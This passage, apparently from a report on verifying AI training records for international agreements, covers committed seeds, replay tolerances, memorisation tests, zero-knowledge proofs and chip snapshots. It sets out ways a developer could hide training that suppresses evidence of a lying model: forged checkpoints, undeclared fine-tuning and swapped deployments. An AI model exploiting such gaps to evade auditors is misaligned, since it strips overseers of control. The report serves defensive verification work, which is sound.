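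Shavit would treat refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. That may deter a developer if the penalty for refusing is worse than the consequences of disclosure. A developer that suppressed a halt trigger may prefer to claim that a disk failure destroyed the checkpoint that would reveal it, unless the penalty for a missing checkpoint is as severe as the halt.

The body can find out early that files are missing. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random requests would have a 96% chance of revealing misreporting if 0.1% of records were misreported, and the same arithmetic applies to missing files. For checkpoints, the body can do better by asking each month for one random piece of every checkpoint, with the hashes that connect the piece to the root. At two megabytes a piece, checking 1,000 checkpoints would require only two gigabytes. A developer that had deleted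 a whole checkpoint would fail the next check. But the check cannot recover the checkpoint, so for a halt rule, hashes alone are too weak for the most important files.

### Why the developer must commit before training

If a developer deposits the manifest after the run, it has had time to fit an honest-looking one to the result. Choi and colleagues describe how an attacker who knows the current weights can construct training examples, or reorder existing ones, so that the next update moves the weights in a chosen direction. Suppose the developer reached checkpoint 710 by penalising suspicious reasoning. It could search for innocuous data that lead from checkpoint 700 to nearly the same weights, and declare those data instead. It could also declare a false starting point by claiming that a model it had already trained was a random initialisation.

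To block this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The developer hashes every training item, joins the hashes with a 32-bit number, and hashes the result to get the seed. The developer chooses the number so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. A public algorithm then turns the seed into the initial weights and the order of the data. Inspectors can recalculate the seed from the item hashes and the 32-bit number, without reading the data.

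The attacker now faces a circular problem. To construct an example that pushes the weights in the right direction, it must know what the weights will be when training reaches that example. Those weights depend on the initialisation and the data order, which depend on s, which depends on the example. Changing one letter of one item changes the initial weights and the whole order. Choi and colleagues support this with an informal argument rather than a proof, and present their methods as an opening proposal for others to attack.

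The method also works when data arrive in stages, as they do in fine-tuning. The developer calculates a new seed for each dataset before training on it. Since fine-tuning starts from existing weights, the seed fixes only the order of the examples. Each dataset must be large enough that the developer cannot search through the possible orders. Ten examples have about 3.6 million orders and r has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a developer could get any order it wanted by trying different values of r. For 2,000 examples, the number of orders has more than 5,700 digits, which makes such a search infeasible.

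The scheme does not work for reinforcement learning, because the training items are the model's own rollouts. The developer cannot hash the rollouts the model will produce after checkpoint 705 until that checkpoint exists, so it cannot calculate s at the start. Treating each batch of rollouts as a new dataset does not restore the protection, since by then the developer knows the weights and can choose the rollouts to suit them. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend precommitment to it. This gap is serious for a halt rule because much of the training that could suppress trigger evidence is reinforcement learning.

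The developer can still commit to everything that produces the rollouts: the environments, the task order, the reward functions and the random seeds for sampling. Once those and the weights are fixed, the developer has little control over what the model writes. If it generated 100 rollouts and kept the ten with the cleanest reasoning, the other 90 seeds would have no rollouts in the record. Inspectors would have to regenerate a sample to confirm that the recorded rollouts came from the committed seeds, and small numerical differences between machines can make a regenerated rollout diverge from the original.

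*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) shows how a developer could log training as it happens by recording every environment step and model update in a hash chain. An auditor then replays the environment from its recorded seed to confirm the logged steps. The paper distinguishes between the proofs such a log can supply and warns against merging them into one "audit score", because confirming that a log is consistent does not certify the original training process.

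In tests of a halt rule, too, the developer should commit to the checkpoint before receiving the test situations. Otherwise it can overfit the checkpoint to the test data, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes. *Certified in Theory* illustrates a certification process with the opposite order, in which the provider sees the audit data before committing to a model.

### A schedule for the example

Suppose the run with 1,000 checkpoints takes 100 days. The developer then saves a checkpoint every 2.4 hours, and checkpoint 700 falls on day 70. The schedule below combines hashes of everything with encrypted copies of the files inspectors would most need.

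| When | What the developer deposits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Hashes and encrypted copies of the code, settings and data manifest, with the number r | Fixes the initial weights and data order before any result exists |
| Before a new dataset, environment or reward function enters the run | Its hash, an encrypted copy, new seeds and a log entry giving the reason | Dates the reason before anyone knows the effect |
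| Every checkpoint | One root covering the weights, optimizer state, data used, and rollouts with scores | Leaves at most 2.4 hours of the record open to rewriting |
| Every tenth checkpoint | Encrypted copies of the weights, optimizer state and the day's data and rollouts, then the result of a trigger test on new situations | Preserves the evidence even if the developer deletes its files |
| End of the run | The final model, in encrypted form, and a list of abandoned branches | Lets inspectors check that the deployed model is the deposited one |

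The 1,000 roots would take up only 32 kilobytes, so the body could publish them to prevent itself or the developer from secretly replacing one. The encrypted copies would need far more storage. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint would cut their number to 100, and inspectors could still rebuild the missing ones approximately by rerunning training on the deposited data from the nearest earlier copy.

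Nguyen and colleagues' method saves more space. Scientists commit to a batch of checkpoints, a random draw selects a few to check, and the scientists delete the rest. In experiments on very small models, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. This method doesn't work for a halt rule, because inspectors may not learn that a particular checkpoint matters until long after the draw, when it may already have been deleted.

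Under a stricter schedule, the developer would commit to the weights, optimizer state and data at every update, leaving no gap between checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does this by hashing a small projection of the weights instead of all of them. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same slowdown held for a model 500 times larger, it could add 19 days to the 100-day run. The system covers only the training updates, so the developer would still need a separate record of how it generated and graded the rollouts.

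On day 70, the developer commits to checkpoint 700, receives 500 new test situations, and finds that the model lies in 20% of them. If the agreement requires the developer to report this and it doesn't, its sealed result will later show that it knew. If it deposited a false result of 1%, inspectors who ran the test on the stored checkpoint would find the 20%. Skipping the test would leave an obvious gap in the record, since the schedule requires a result at every tenth checkpoint.

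Before training continues, the developer also has to deposit the repaired grader and the 2,000 examples, with its reasons for adding them. It might give a vague reason such as "improve honesty". But if the developer named the faulty grader as the likely cause on day 70, a day before the score fell to 1%, inspectors would have much better evidence of a real repair than if it gave the same explanation afterwards.

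## Testing whether a deposited record is authentic

The day 70 log entry identifying the faulty grader helps the developer only if the rest of the deposit records training that really happened. Matching hashes show that the files haven't changed since they were deposited, but the files could have been false from the start. Inspectors can check this in two main ways: by rerunning parts of the training and comparing the results with the deposited checkpoints, or by looking in the weights for traces that the declared data should have left.

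### From proof of learning to proof of training data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first method, though its purpose was to let a company that suspects someone of stealing its model show that it trained the model itself. During training, the company saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the data, a hash of each batch and the settings. A verifier later loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the declared training up to the next one, and checks that the result is close to that next checkpoint. If the model started from earlier weights, as fine-tuned models do, those weights need their own proof, and so on back to randomly initialized weights.

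To save work, the verifier replays only the largest weight updates in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and a forger's shortcuts are easier to detect in large ones.

Jia and colleagues consider a training record secure if forging it takes at least as much computing as training the model honestly. That standard deters a thief, who gains nothing from a forgery that takes as much computing as training the model. But it is too weak for a halt rule, because a developer that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run might be willing to spend as much again to save it.

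Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, proof of training data, which has to hold against any forger whose computation is feasible at all. A testing procedure meets it if two things are true:

- If the developer declares the data it really used, the verifier accepts the record with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the developer declares any other data, the verifier rejects the record with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible method the developer used to construct it.

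The rate of false accusations, δ₁, and the rate of missed forgeries, δ₂, must both be far below one half. Under a halt rule, a false accusation could stop an honest developer's run, so keeping δ₁ low is as important as keeping δ₂ low.

A false record can break this standard in two ways. It is unfaithful if the checkpoints do not follow from the declared data, and it is not unique if they would also follow from another dataset. The dataset-dependent seed addresses uniqueness, and the tests below address faithfulness. Choi and colleagues call these tests heuristics and do not claim that they meet the definition. A year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed two unsolved problems with proof of learning: keeping it practical as training runs grow, and making it hold up against determined cheats.

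### Segment replay and its tolerance

A segment is the training between two neighbouring checkpoints. To replay it, inspectors start from the first checkpoint, apply the declared data and settings, and measure how far they end up from the second. Choi and colleagues use this formula:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) / 2 ]

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the deposited checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the inspectors' result from replaying the training, and the double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. The numerator is the distance between the replayed result and the deposited one. The denominator is the average of the distances the weights moved in the recorded training and in the replay. The segment passes if the error stays below a tolerance ε in nearly all replays.

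Suppose checkpoints 705 and 706 lie 10 units apart, and the inspectors' replay also travels 10 units but ends 0.3 units from the deposited checkpoint 706. Dividing the gap by the distance travelled gives an error of 0.03. If the developer had used a different reward function, the replay might end 6 units away, giving an error of 0.6. Two unrelated movements of equal length would give about 1.4, since they would be almost at right angles in a space with a trillion dimensions. The division is needed because the weights move much less when the learning rate is low, so a gap of 0.3 units could be trivial in one segment and very large in another.

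On ordinary hardware, even an honest record has an error above zero. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trace this to the way computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow because training feeds every result into the next step.

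Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Two makes of chip can also draw different random numbers from the same seed. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that a correct computation may therefore fail to match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it, even on the same hardware if the chip schedules the work differently.

Inspectors can set the tolerance by replaying an honest segment several times and measuring how much the results differ. But any undeclared training with an effect smaller than the tolerance will then pass. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that a series of small shifts, each within the tolerance, can move a model a long way. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which a secure processor recomputes randomly chosen steps and ends the training if a discrepancy exceeds the tolerance. The processor also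 keeps a running total of the smaller discrepancies and certifies the model only if that total stays within a limit. Inspectors of a halt rule could keep a similar total for each run.

The tolerance also weakens the storage schedule, because the international body holds only hashes of nine checkpoints in ten. If the inspectors' version of checkpoint 706 differs from the developer's in a single digit, the hashes will not match, and the inspectors cannot tell whether the gap was 0.3 units or 6. To compare actual weights, they would have to replay all ten segments from checkpoint 700 to 710, and the result would include ten segments' worth of noise.

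### Replay without noise

Developers can avoid the need for a tolerance by making training repeatable to the last bit, the area where research has advanced most since 2023. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced every one exactly. All the steps were low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The auditor also needed the same software and type of chip as the developer.

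They then tested whether an audit of this kind detects false entries. Before a 100-step run on a 7-billion-parameter model, they planned three: a wrong loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its data), a wrong figure for the size of an update, and an update that the record listed but the trainer had skipped. After the record was sealed, an independent program drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the record gave the size of the update as zero but the replay gave 0.085. Targeted checks caught the other two false entries. The audit took about 145 seconds and the training itself took 363, so the audit added substantial time to a run this short.

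Exact repeatability also slows training, because the chips must add numbers in a fixed order instead of the fastest one. In the 7-billion-parameter tests, it added 13% to 50% to the training time, with the highest figure for the longest texts. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, give a lower range of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model of the same size on eight chips. They also identify a harder case, in which developers split each layer of a model across several chips and the existing repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%.

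Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn went further and made a whole pre-training run reproducible on different kinds of hardware. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps for their 1.61-billion-parameter model, Open-1B. Anyone with a suitable NVIDIA or Apple chip, or an ordinary processor, can replay a step and compare the result exactly. Making the run reproducible made training about five times slower than with standard optimised software.

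At that rate the example's 100-day run would take 500 days, which no developer would accept. An extra 13% to 50% would make it 113 to 150 days, which might be tolerable if every competitor faced the same delay. *OVIG*, however, describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training. The largest model in these demonstrations had only 14 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as the example's.

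A compromise is to require exactness only from the auditors. *Hawkeye* exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, which could let an auditor repeat a calculation without owning the developer's hardware. Matrix multiplication is most but not all of the arithmetic in training, so *Hawkeye* is so far only one component of a replay system.

### Memorisation tests

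Replay takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues also looked for a test that needs little compute and that inspectors could run on every segment. It uses the fact that a model fits data unusually well just after training on it, an effect that fades as training continues. If the developer trained on the declared data between checkpoints 705 and 706, checkpoint 706 should predict that data slightly better than similar data it was never trained on.

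They measure this with the loss:

memorisation of an example = average loss on held-out data − loss on the example

Held-out data are examples the developer set aside and did not train on. Suppose their average loss is 3.0 at both checkpoint 705 and checkpoint 706, while the average loss on the segment's declared examples falls from 3.0 to 2.9. Memorisation, the gap between the two losses, has risen from 0 to 0.1 over the segment, as it should. If memorisation of the declared examples does not rise, or rises at some other checkpoint, the record is suspect.

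Inspectors can sample 100 examples from a segment rather than test them all, and count how many show a larger rise than the median for the training data as a whole. If the model had not just trained on those examples, about 50 would. A count of 65 or more would then occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so it would be good evidence that the model had just trained on them.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint directly after that segment. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact order of the training data, and was clearer in the version with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

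They then constructed four kinds of false record.

| False record | What the experiment did | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | Caught it: memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly | Unusually large change in the weights at the join |
| Invented checkpoints | Filled in checkpoints by averaging between two real ones | Caught it with a 1% sample of the data | The loss curve could look normal |
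| Undeclared extra data | Added 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | Missed it | Unusually large change in the weights, which replay confirmed |
| Declared data left out | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Caught it with a 1% sample | Replay can confirm it |

The test for skipped data checks whether any declared examples behave like held-out ones. By definition, 10% of held-out examples fall in the lowest tenth for held-out data. If the developer skipped half of a segment, the skipped examples should fall there at the same 10% rate and the rest hardly ever, so about 5% of the declared examples would be in the lowest tenth. Dividing 5% by 10% suggests that the developer skipped at most half of the segment. Because this is only an upper limit, replay is needed to determine whether the developer skipped anything.

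With a 1% sample, these tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the training did. Inspectors calculate the loss for four sets of examples, each 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much computing as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. Replay takes additional computing.

For a halt rule, the failure on undeclared data is the most serious result in the table. Inspectors can't test whether a model has memorized examples they have never seen, so they depend on the size of the weight change to choose which segments to replay. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens (fragments of words). Two thousand written examples of 1,000 tokens each would total 2 million tokens, or 0.4% of a segment. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol would miss small direct changes to the weights and a modest amount of extra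 data in a few segments. They also expect that someone could combine different kinds of false records to defeat tests that work on each kind alone.

The test works much better for declared examples. If the manifest lists the 2,000 examples of candid reasoning between checkpoints 700 and 710, inspectors can check whether memorisation of them rose there and not earlier. That would support the developer's account of when it added them. The rise may be faint, though. Choi and colleagues found that the effect weakens towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and developers often fine-tune at low rates too.

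Liu and Sharma check for extra data by recording a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replaying a random 1% of updates while training runs. In their tests, this caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time, in any amount that earlier research had found large enough to poison a model. Under the same conditions, the 2023 memorisation test could not reliably detect additions. They also tried to alter a model without changing its fingerprint, and the system still detected every change that meaningfully affected the model's output.

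In Liu and Sharma's practical version, the program that signs the record runs on the trainer's own computers. They assume that the trainer cannot extract, alter or imitate the program, and they disguise its code to make doing so difficult. This assumption is a weakness that matters more between rival states than between scientists. A government that suspects a rival's state-backed company of cheating is unlikely to find disguised code sufficient, and would want the signing program to run on hardware that it had helped to inspect.

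### How many segments to replay

If inspectors choose segments at random, the chance of catching a false record depends on how many segments are false. For N segments of which k are false, and s replays, Xia and colleagues give the probability of drawing at least one false segment as:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from N. The fraction is the probability that every replayed segment is honest.

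If inspectors replay 100 of a run's 1,000 segments, chosen at random, they have about a 65% chance of catching at least one false segment when 10 are false, and a 10% chance when only one is. To reach 95%, they would need to replay about 260 segments if 10 are false and 950 if only one is.

A developer may need to falsify only one segment of the record to hide an undeclared change to the model. Xia and colleagues note that once a model's state is corrupt, later steps can still be valid, because each one follows correctly from the state before it. If the model underwent an undeclared change between checkpoints 705 and 706, every later segment would still replay perfectly.

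The calculation assumes that a replay always exposes a false segment. If the tolerance is loose enough to hide half of the false segments, the 65% chance of detection falls to about 40%. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can draw each false segment separately. If they hold only every tenth checkpoint, they have to draw blocks of ten segments, and the same amount of work covers 10 of the 100 blocks. Ten false segments between checkpoints 700 and 710 would then fall in a single block, which has a 10% chance of being drawn. Liu and Sharma's results call for the same caution, since they spread their false data evenly over the run. A 1% replay rate would catch at least one of 10 altered updates only about 10% of the time.

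Inspectors can do much better if they know where to look. The fall in the deception score points to ten segments, and replaying all of them means repeating only 1% of the original training. Choi and colleagues replay every segment that looks odd and then some random ones, partly to learn what a normal segment looks like in that run.

Focusing on suspicious steps can also slow an audit. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by unusual changes in the loss and in the size of the updates, and concentrated their replays on the top 15%. When the false steps used a learning rate four times too high, this cut audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on the number of false steps. When the trainer had skipped five updates, none of them ranked in the top 15%, and the audit took 38% longer than one with random draws. The researchers already knew which steps were false when they calculated how many to replay,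 which real inspectors would not. For a halt rule, it would be sensible to replay every step in the stretch where trigger evidence faded and to choose the rest mostly at random. Inspectors should make the random draw only after the developer has committed to the record.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it ran a calculation on committed data without revealing the data. The proof is a short file that anyone can check in seconds. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), most existing protocols for training prove the whole process, showing step by step that the final model follows from the committed data and a random seed. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the proof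 fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting.

Such a proof has no tolerance to exploit, but it is slow to produce. According to the survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a single step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving the ten segments in the example, which took one day to train, would take about 1,000 days on the same hardware. Developers could prove only randomly chosen steps, as do some of the systems reviewed in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), but then the chance of detecting a false step would again depend on how many steps were sampled.

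A second difficulty is that these proofs work with exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the model into that form first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof then covers a different calculation from the one the chips performed, which matters when the purpose is to show what happened on those chips.

Their own design, published in June 2026, is meant to remove both obstacles. The developer commits to hashes of intermediate results while training runs, and devices on the network record the traffic between computers, so the developer cannot claim a calculation that never took place. An auditor later picks a step. The developer reruns it and proves, using the chips' actual rounding rules, that a few thousand randomly chosen numbers agree with the hashes. With 4,605 numbers, the auditor could miss a very small error but would almost certainly notice one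 that affected 1% of the step's numbers, since the chance of missing it is 0.99^4,605, or about 1 in 10²⁰.

Nobody has built this yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They list thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is a proof of backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. The current models they cite with close to a trillion parameters are mixture-of-experts models, so the design would probably not cover the model in the example. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which sets out a design for arms-control-style agreements, makes replay in isolated facilities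 its main plan and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. The same order seems right for a halt rule.

### Replaying reinforcement learning

Although Choi and colleagues' protocol excludes reinforcement learning, inspectors can check each stage of it separately once the rollouts are in the deposit:

1. They give the recorded text to the deposited checkpoint and calculate how likely the model was to write each word. A rollout from another source would often contain words that this checkpoint would almost never choose. This is more robust to noise than generating the rollout again.
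2. They repeat the model's recorded actions in the environment, from the recorded seed, and confirm that the environment responds as the log describes.
3. They run the deposited grader on each rollout and compare the scores.
4. They calculate the update from the rollouts and scores. With both fixed, this is ordinary training, and they can use segment replay to see whether it leads to the next checkpoint.

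The third and fourth checks reinforce each other. Suppose the developer penalised suspicious reasoning but deposited a grader without the penalty. If the developer recorded the scores used in training, the deposited grader would not reproduce them. If the developer instead recorded the deposited grader's scores, an update computed from them would not produce the deposited checkpoint.

The hash-chained log in *Auditability Is Not One Property* would support the second and fourth checks, since it records a hash of each update and hashes of the model before and after it. Inspectors need the fourth check to connect the log to the training, but for large models that check faces all the earlier problems of noise and tolerance. Learned graders also add some noise to the third check.

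At least one developer has audited training logs at a realistic scale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with 147 environments that was audited every one to three days. Each audit covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. The auditors extracted every tool result, reward and error. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, they used the model's edit history to rebuild the work that the grader had scored, then checked what it did. They were looking for exploited graders and faulty environments in their own run and had no reason to suspect forged logs. Still, the audits show that a developer can keep records detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct what the grader saw.

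Memorisation tests are likely to be less useful here, because the model wrote the rollouts itself and so already gave them fairly high probability before it trained on them. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) examines whether an auditor can tell from a finished model which prompts the developer used, and notes that prompts the model already handled well often leave only a weak trace. Prompts on which the model improved a great deal are easier to detect. If reinforcement learning between checkpoints 700 and 710 cut the rate of lying from 20% to 1%, the prompts responsible may be among the easier ones to detect, provided inspectors have them to test.

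## Training that was left out of the record

By replaying the segments and matching the hashes, inspectors can confirm that the recorded training took place, but not that it was the only training. The developer in the example could have a flawless record of 1,000 checkpoints and also a second version of the model that it fine-tuned one afternoon on undeclared data.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues count proving that something does not exist among the basic difficulties of verifying AI agreements. A company or state can prove that something exists by producing it, but to prove that it doesn't exist, they would have to account for everywhere it could be. For example, a developer can give a convincing account of what one team did but can hardly prove that no other team exists. Inspectors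 can ask for the files from the declared training between checkpoints 705 and 706 and rerun it, but no file could show them that no other training took place.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways in which inspectors cope with this. They work from declarations, which are specific enough to be shown false. They look for omissions and inconsistencies in what a party has declared. And they measure a resource that training needs and whose total quantity is known, such as computer chips. The more chip time the declared work accounts for, the less remains for anything else. How much this last method helps depends on how much chip time the hidden training would take.

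### Changed checkpoints and changed copies

Suppose the developer gave the model an undeclared hour of training after checkpoint 705, and the deposited checkpoint 706 includes the result. Unless the effect is smaller than the tolerance, segment replay will show that something is missing from the record and roughly when it happened, but not what it was. This is true whether the developer used the same computers or others.

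Suppose the developer copies checkpoint 1,000, trains the copy, and leaves the original in the deposit. Every segment in the record still replays correctly, because the record is accurate about the training it covers. Inspectors could replay the whole run and learn nothing about the copy. This matters for a halt rule if the developer later releases the copy in place of the model the inspectors examined.

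### Matching the deployed model to the deposit

Inspectors can detect a substitution by hashing the weights on the servers that answer users and comparing the result with the deposited hash of checkpoint 1,000. Unlike replay, this check needs no tolerance, because copying a file involves no rounding.

Developers often compress a model before deployment by storing each weight with fewer digits, which changes the hash. They would have to deposit the compression code too, so that inspectors could compress checkpoint 1,000 themselves and hash the result.

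Inspectors also need to know that the file they hashed is the one the servers are running. Harack and colleagues describe several mechanisms for this. A model registry would list each model's fingerprint with its maker, test results and the computing that went into it. Chips could log each model loaded into their memory and when. More ambitiously, inspectors could send a chip a random problem that it can answer within about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model is already in its memory. Loading a different model takes at least seconds, so a chip running something else would answer too late. Inspectors would check the answers afterwards on a neutral cluster, and could challenge all the declared chips at once so that none could answer for another. Nobody has designed a suitable problem yet.

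All of this assumes that the deployed model stays the same. If the developer updates it every day, it soon stops matching the last deposited checkpoint, and an honest update looks just like a substitution. The agreement would have to treat each update as another segment of the training record, with the developer depositing the new data and hash before the updated model went into service. Daily updates would add 365 checkpoints a year for as long as the model was in use, and each would need its own trigger test. A model that learns continuously from its users has no natural point at which to make a deposit. The agreement could set a maximum interval between deposits, but during each interval nobody could confirm which model was running.

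Hash matching also works only on deployments that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that checks on public products would miss a model that a company uses only internally. Finding such a model requires evidence from the chips that trained or ran it.

### Random snapshots of chip memory

Shavit designed a system for discovering training runs that nobody has declared. It relies on modified firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and works in four steps:

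1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model takes up many chips, so each copy contains only a fragment of it, called a shard.
2. The chip hashes the shard and stores the hash where only the firmware can write. The owner keeps the shard itself.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. They can do this in the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site.
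4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching shard and a training record that leads to it.

If the developer has no such record, it has trained something it did not declare. Shavit's system requires records of small runs as well as large ones, because inspectors can't tell the size of a run from a single shard. That suits a halt rule, under which a small run could matter as much as a large one.

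Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips that inspectors must sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] × Tₘ / T

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, H is the size of the run in arithmetic operations, and a is the number of operations a chip can perform per day. The run lasts T days, the developer owns C chips, each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, and the monitoring period is Tₘ days.

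The run must have used at least H/aT chips, so H/aTC is the share of the developer's chips that took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the probability that a chip took at least one snapshot in the period. The product of the two is the probability that a single inspection finds evidence, and the logarithms convert this into the number of inspections needed.

A training run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, needs about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Shavit assumes NVIDIA H100 chips working at their peak rate of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run would take about 3,640 chip-days, or 121 chips for 30 days. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, about 0.12% of them took part. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips that took part would hold a hash from the run. Inspecting one chip at random would then have a 0.115% chance of finding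 such a hash, and inspectors would need about 2,000 inspections every 30 days for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-days | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3,640 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 115,000 | 771 | 77,200 |
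| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 1.47 million | 60 | 6,020 |

These are Shavit's figures, although his formula gives about 758 for the second model rather than 771. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more of the chips. About 60 inspections a year would be enough to detect the pre-training of a model the size of the one in the example.

Shavit wanted to enforce limits on the size of training runs, so a snapshot is evidence against the developer only if it was taken after the run passed the limit. Strictly speaking, the figures in the table therefore apply to runs that reach twice the stated size. A halt rule would not need this doubling, since any shard without a training record would be evidence, even at the first step of the run.

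More inspections would not close some of the system's gaps. The register has to include every chip, but by 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands without the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he would exempt some chips from taking snapshots. His guarantee covers only the chips that the owner allows inspectors to monitor.

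### How small a fine-tuning run can be

A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with 1 trillion parameters and 100 million tokens of fine-tuning data, that comes to:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

At Shavit's peak rate, this would take about 7 chip-days, or ten minutes on 1,000 chips. Chips operate well below their peak rate in real training, so it might take two or three times as long. Shavit projects that pre-training the same model would take about 200,000 times as many operations.

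At 0.1 snapshots per chip-day, a run of 7 chip-days produces 0.7 snapshots on average. The chance that it produces none is e^(−0.7), or about 50%, so inspectors would miss about half of such runs even if they examined all 100,000 chips. With the 2,000 monthly inspections that catch a GPT-3-sized run 90% of the time, they would catch a 7-chip-day run about 1.4% of the time.

An even smaller run, with one pass over the 2,000 examples of candid reasoning at 1,000 tokens each, would take a little over three chip-hours.

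More frequent snapshots would help, but they would slow down all training. If every chip took a snapshot each hour, a run of 7 chip-days would produce about 170 snapshots. Chips that train a model together work in step, so when one freezes for a snapshot, the others may have to wait. In a run on 1,000 chips, one would freeze every 3.6 seconds on average.

Accounting for chip time has the same problem of scale. 100,000 chips provide 10 million chip-days over 100 days. If inspectors can explain 99% of that time, the remaining 1% is enough for about 14,000 fine-tuning runs of this size.

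Shavit says that his framework does not apply to small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing models. Later work mostly keeps this focus on large-scale training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for instance, centers on a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and excludes consumer chips. This focus suits a rule about creating powerful models, but it leaves a serious gap for a halt rule, because the powerful model already exists and the developer needs very little computing power to change how it behaves.

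### Other evidence of small runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own if fully developed. The layers are designed for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. A rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data would be within their scope, but a rule about 100% might not be, since a developer could break it with a small amount of computing. The last column of the table estimates what each layer could contribute on a run of 7 chip-days.

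| Layer | Source of evidence | Likely value for a run of 7 chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they run | High, if the features are secure |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips or servers | High, if they cover most of the traffic |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | Low, because the run is smaller than the measurement error |
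| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Depends on reaching someone who knows |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Uncertain, and hard for other states to check |

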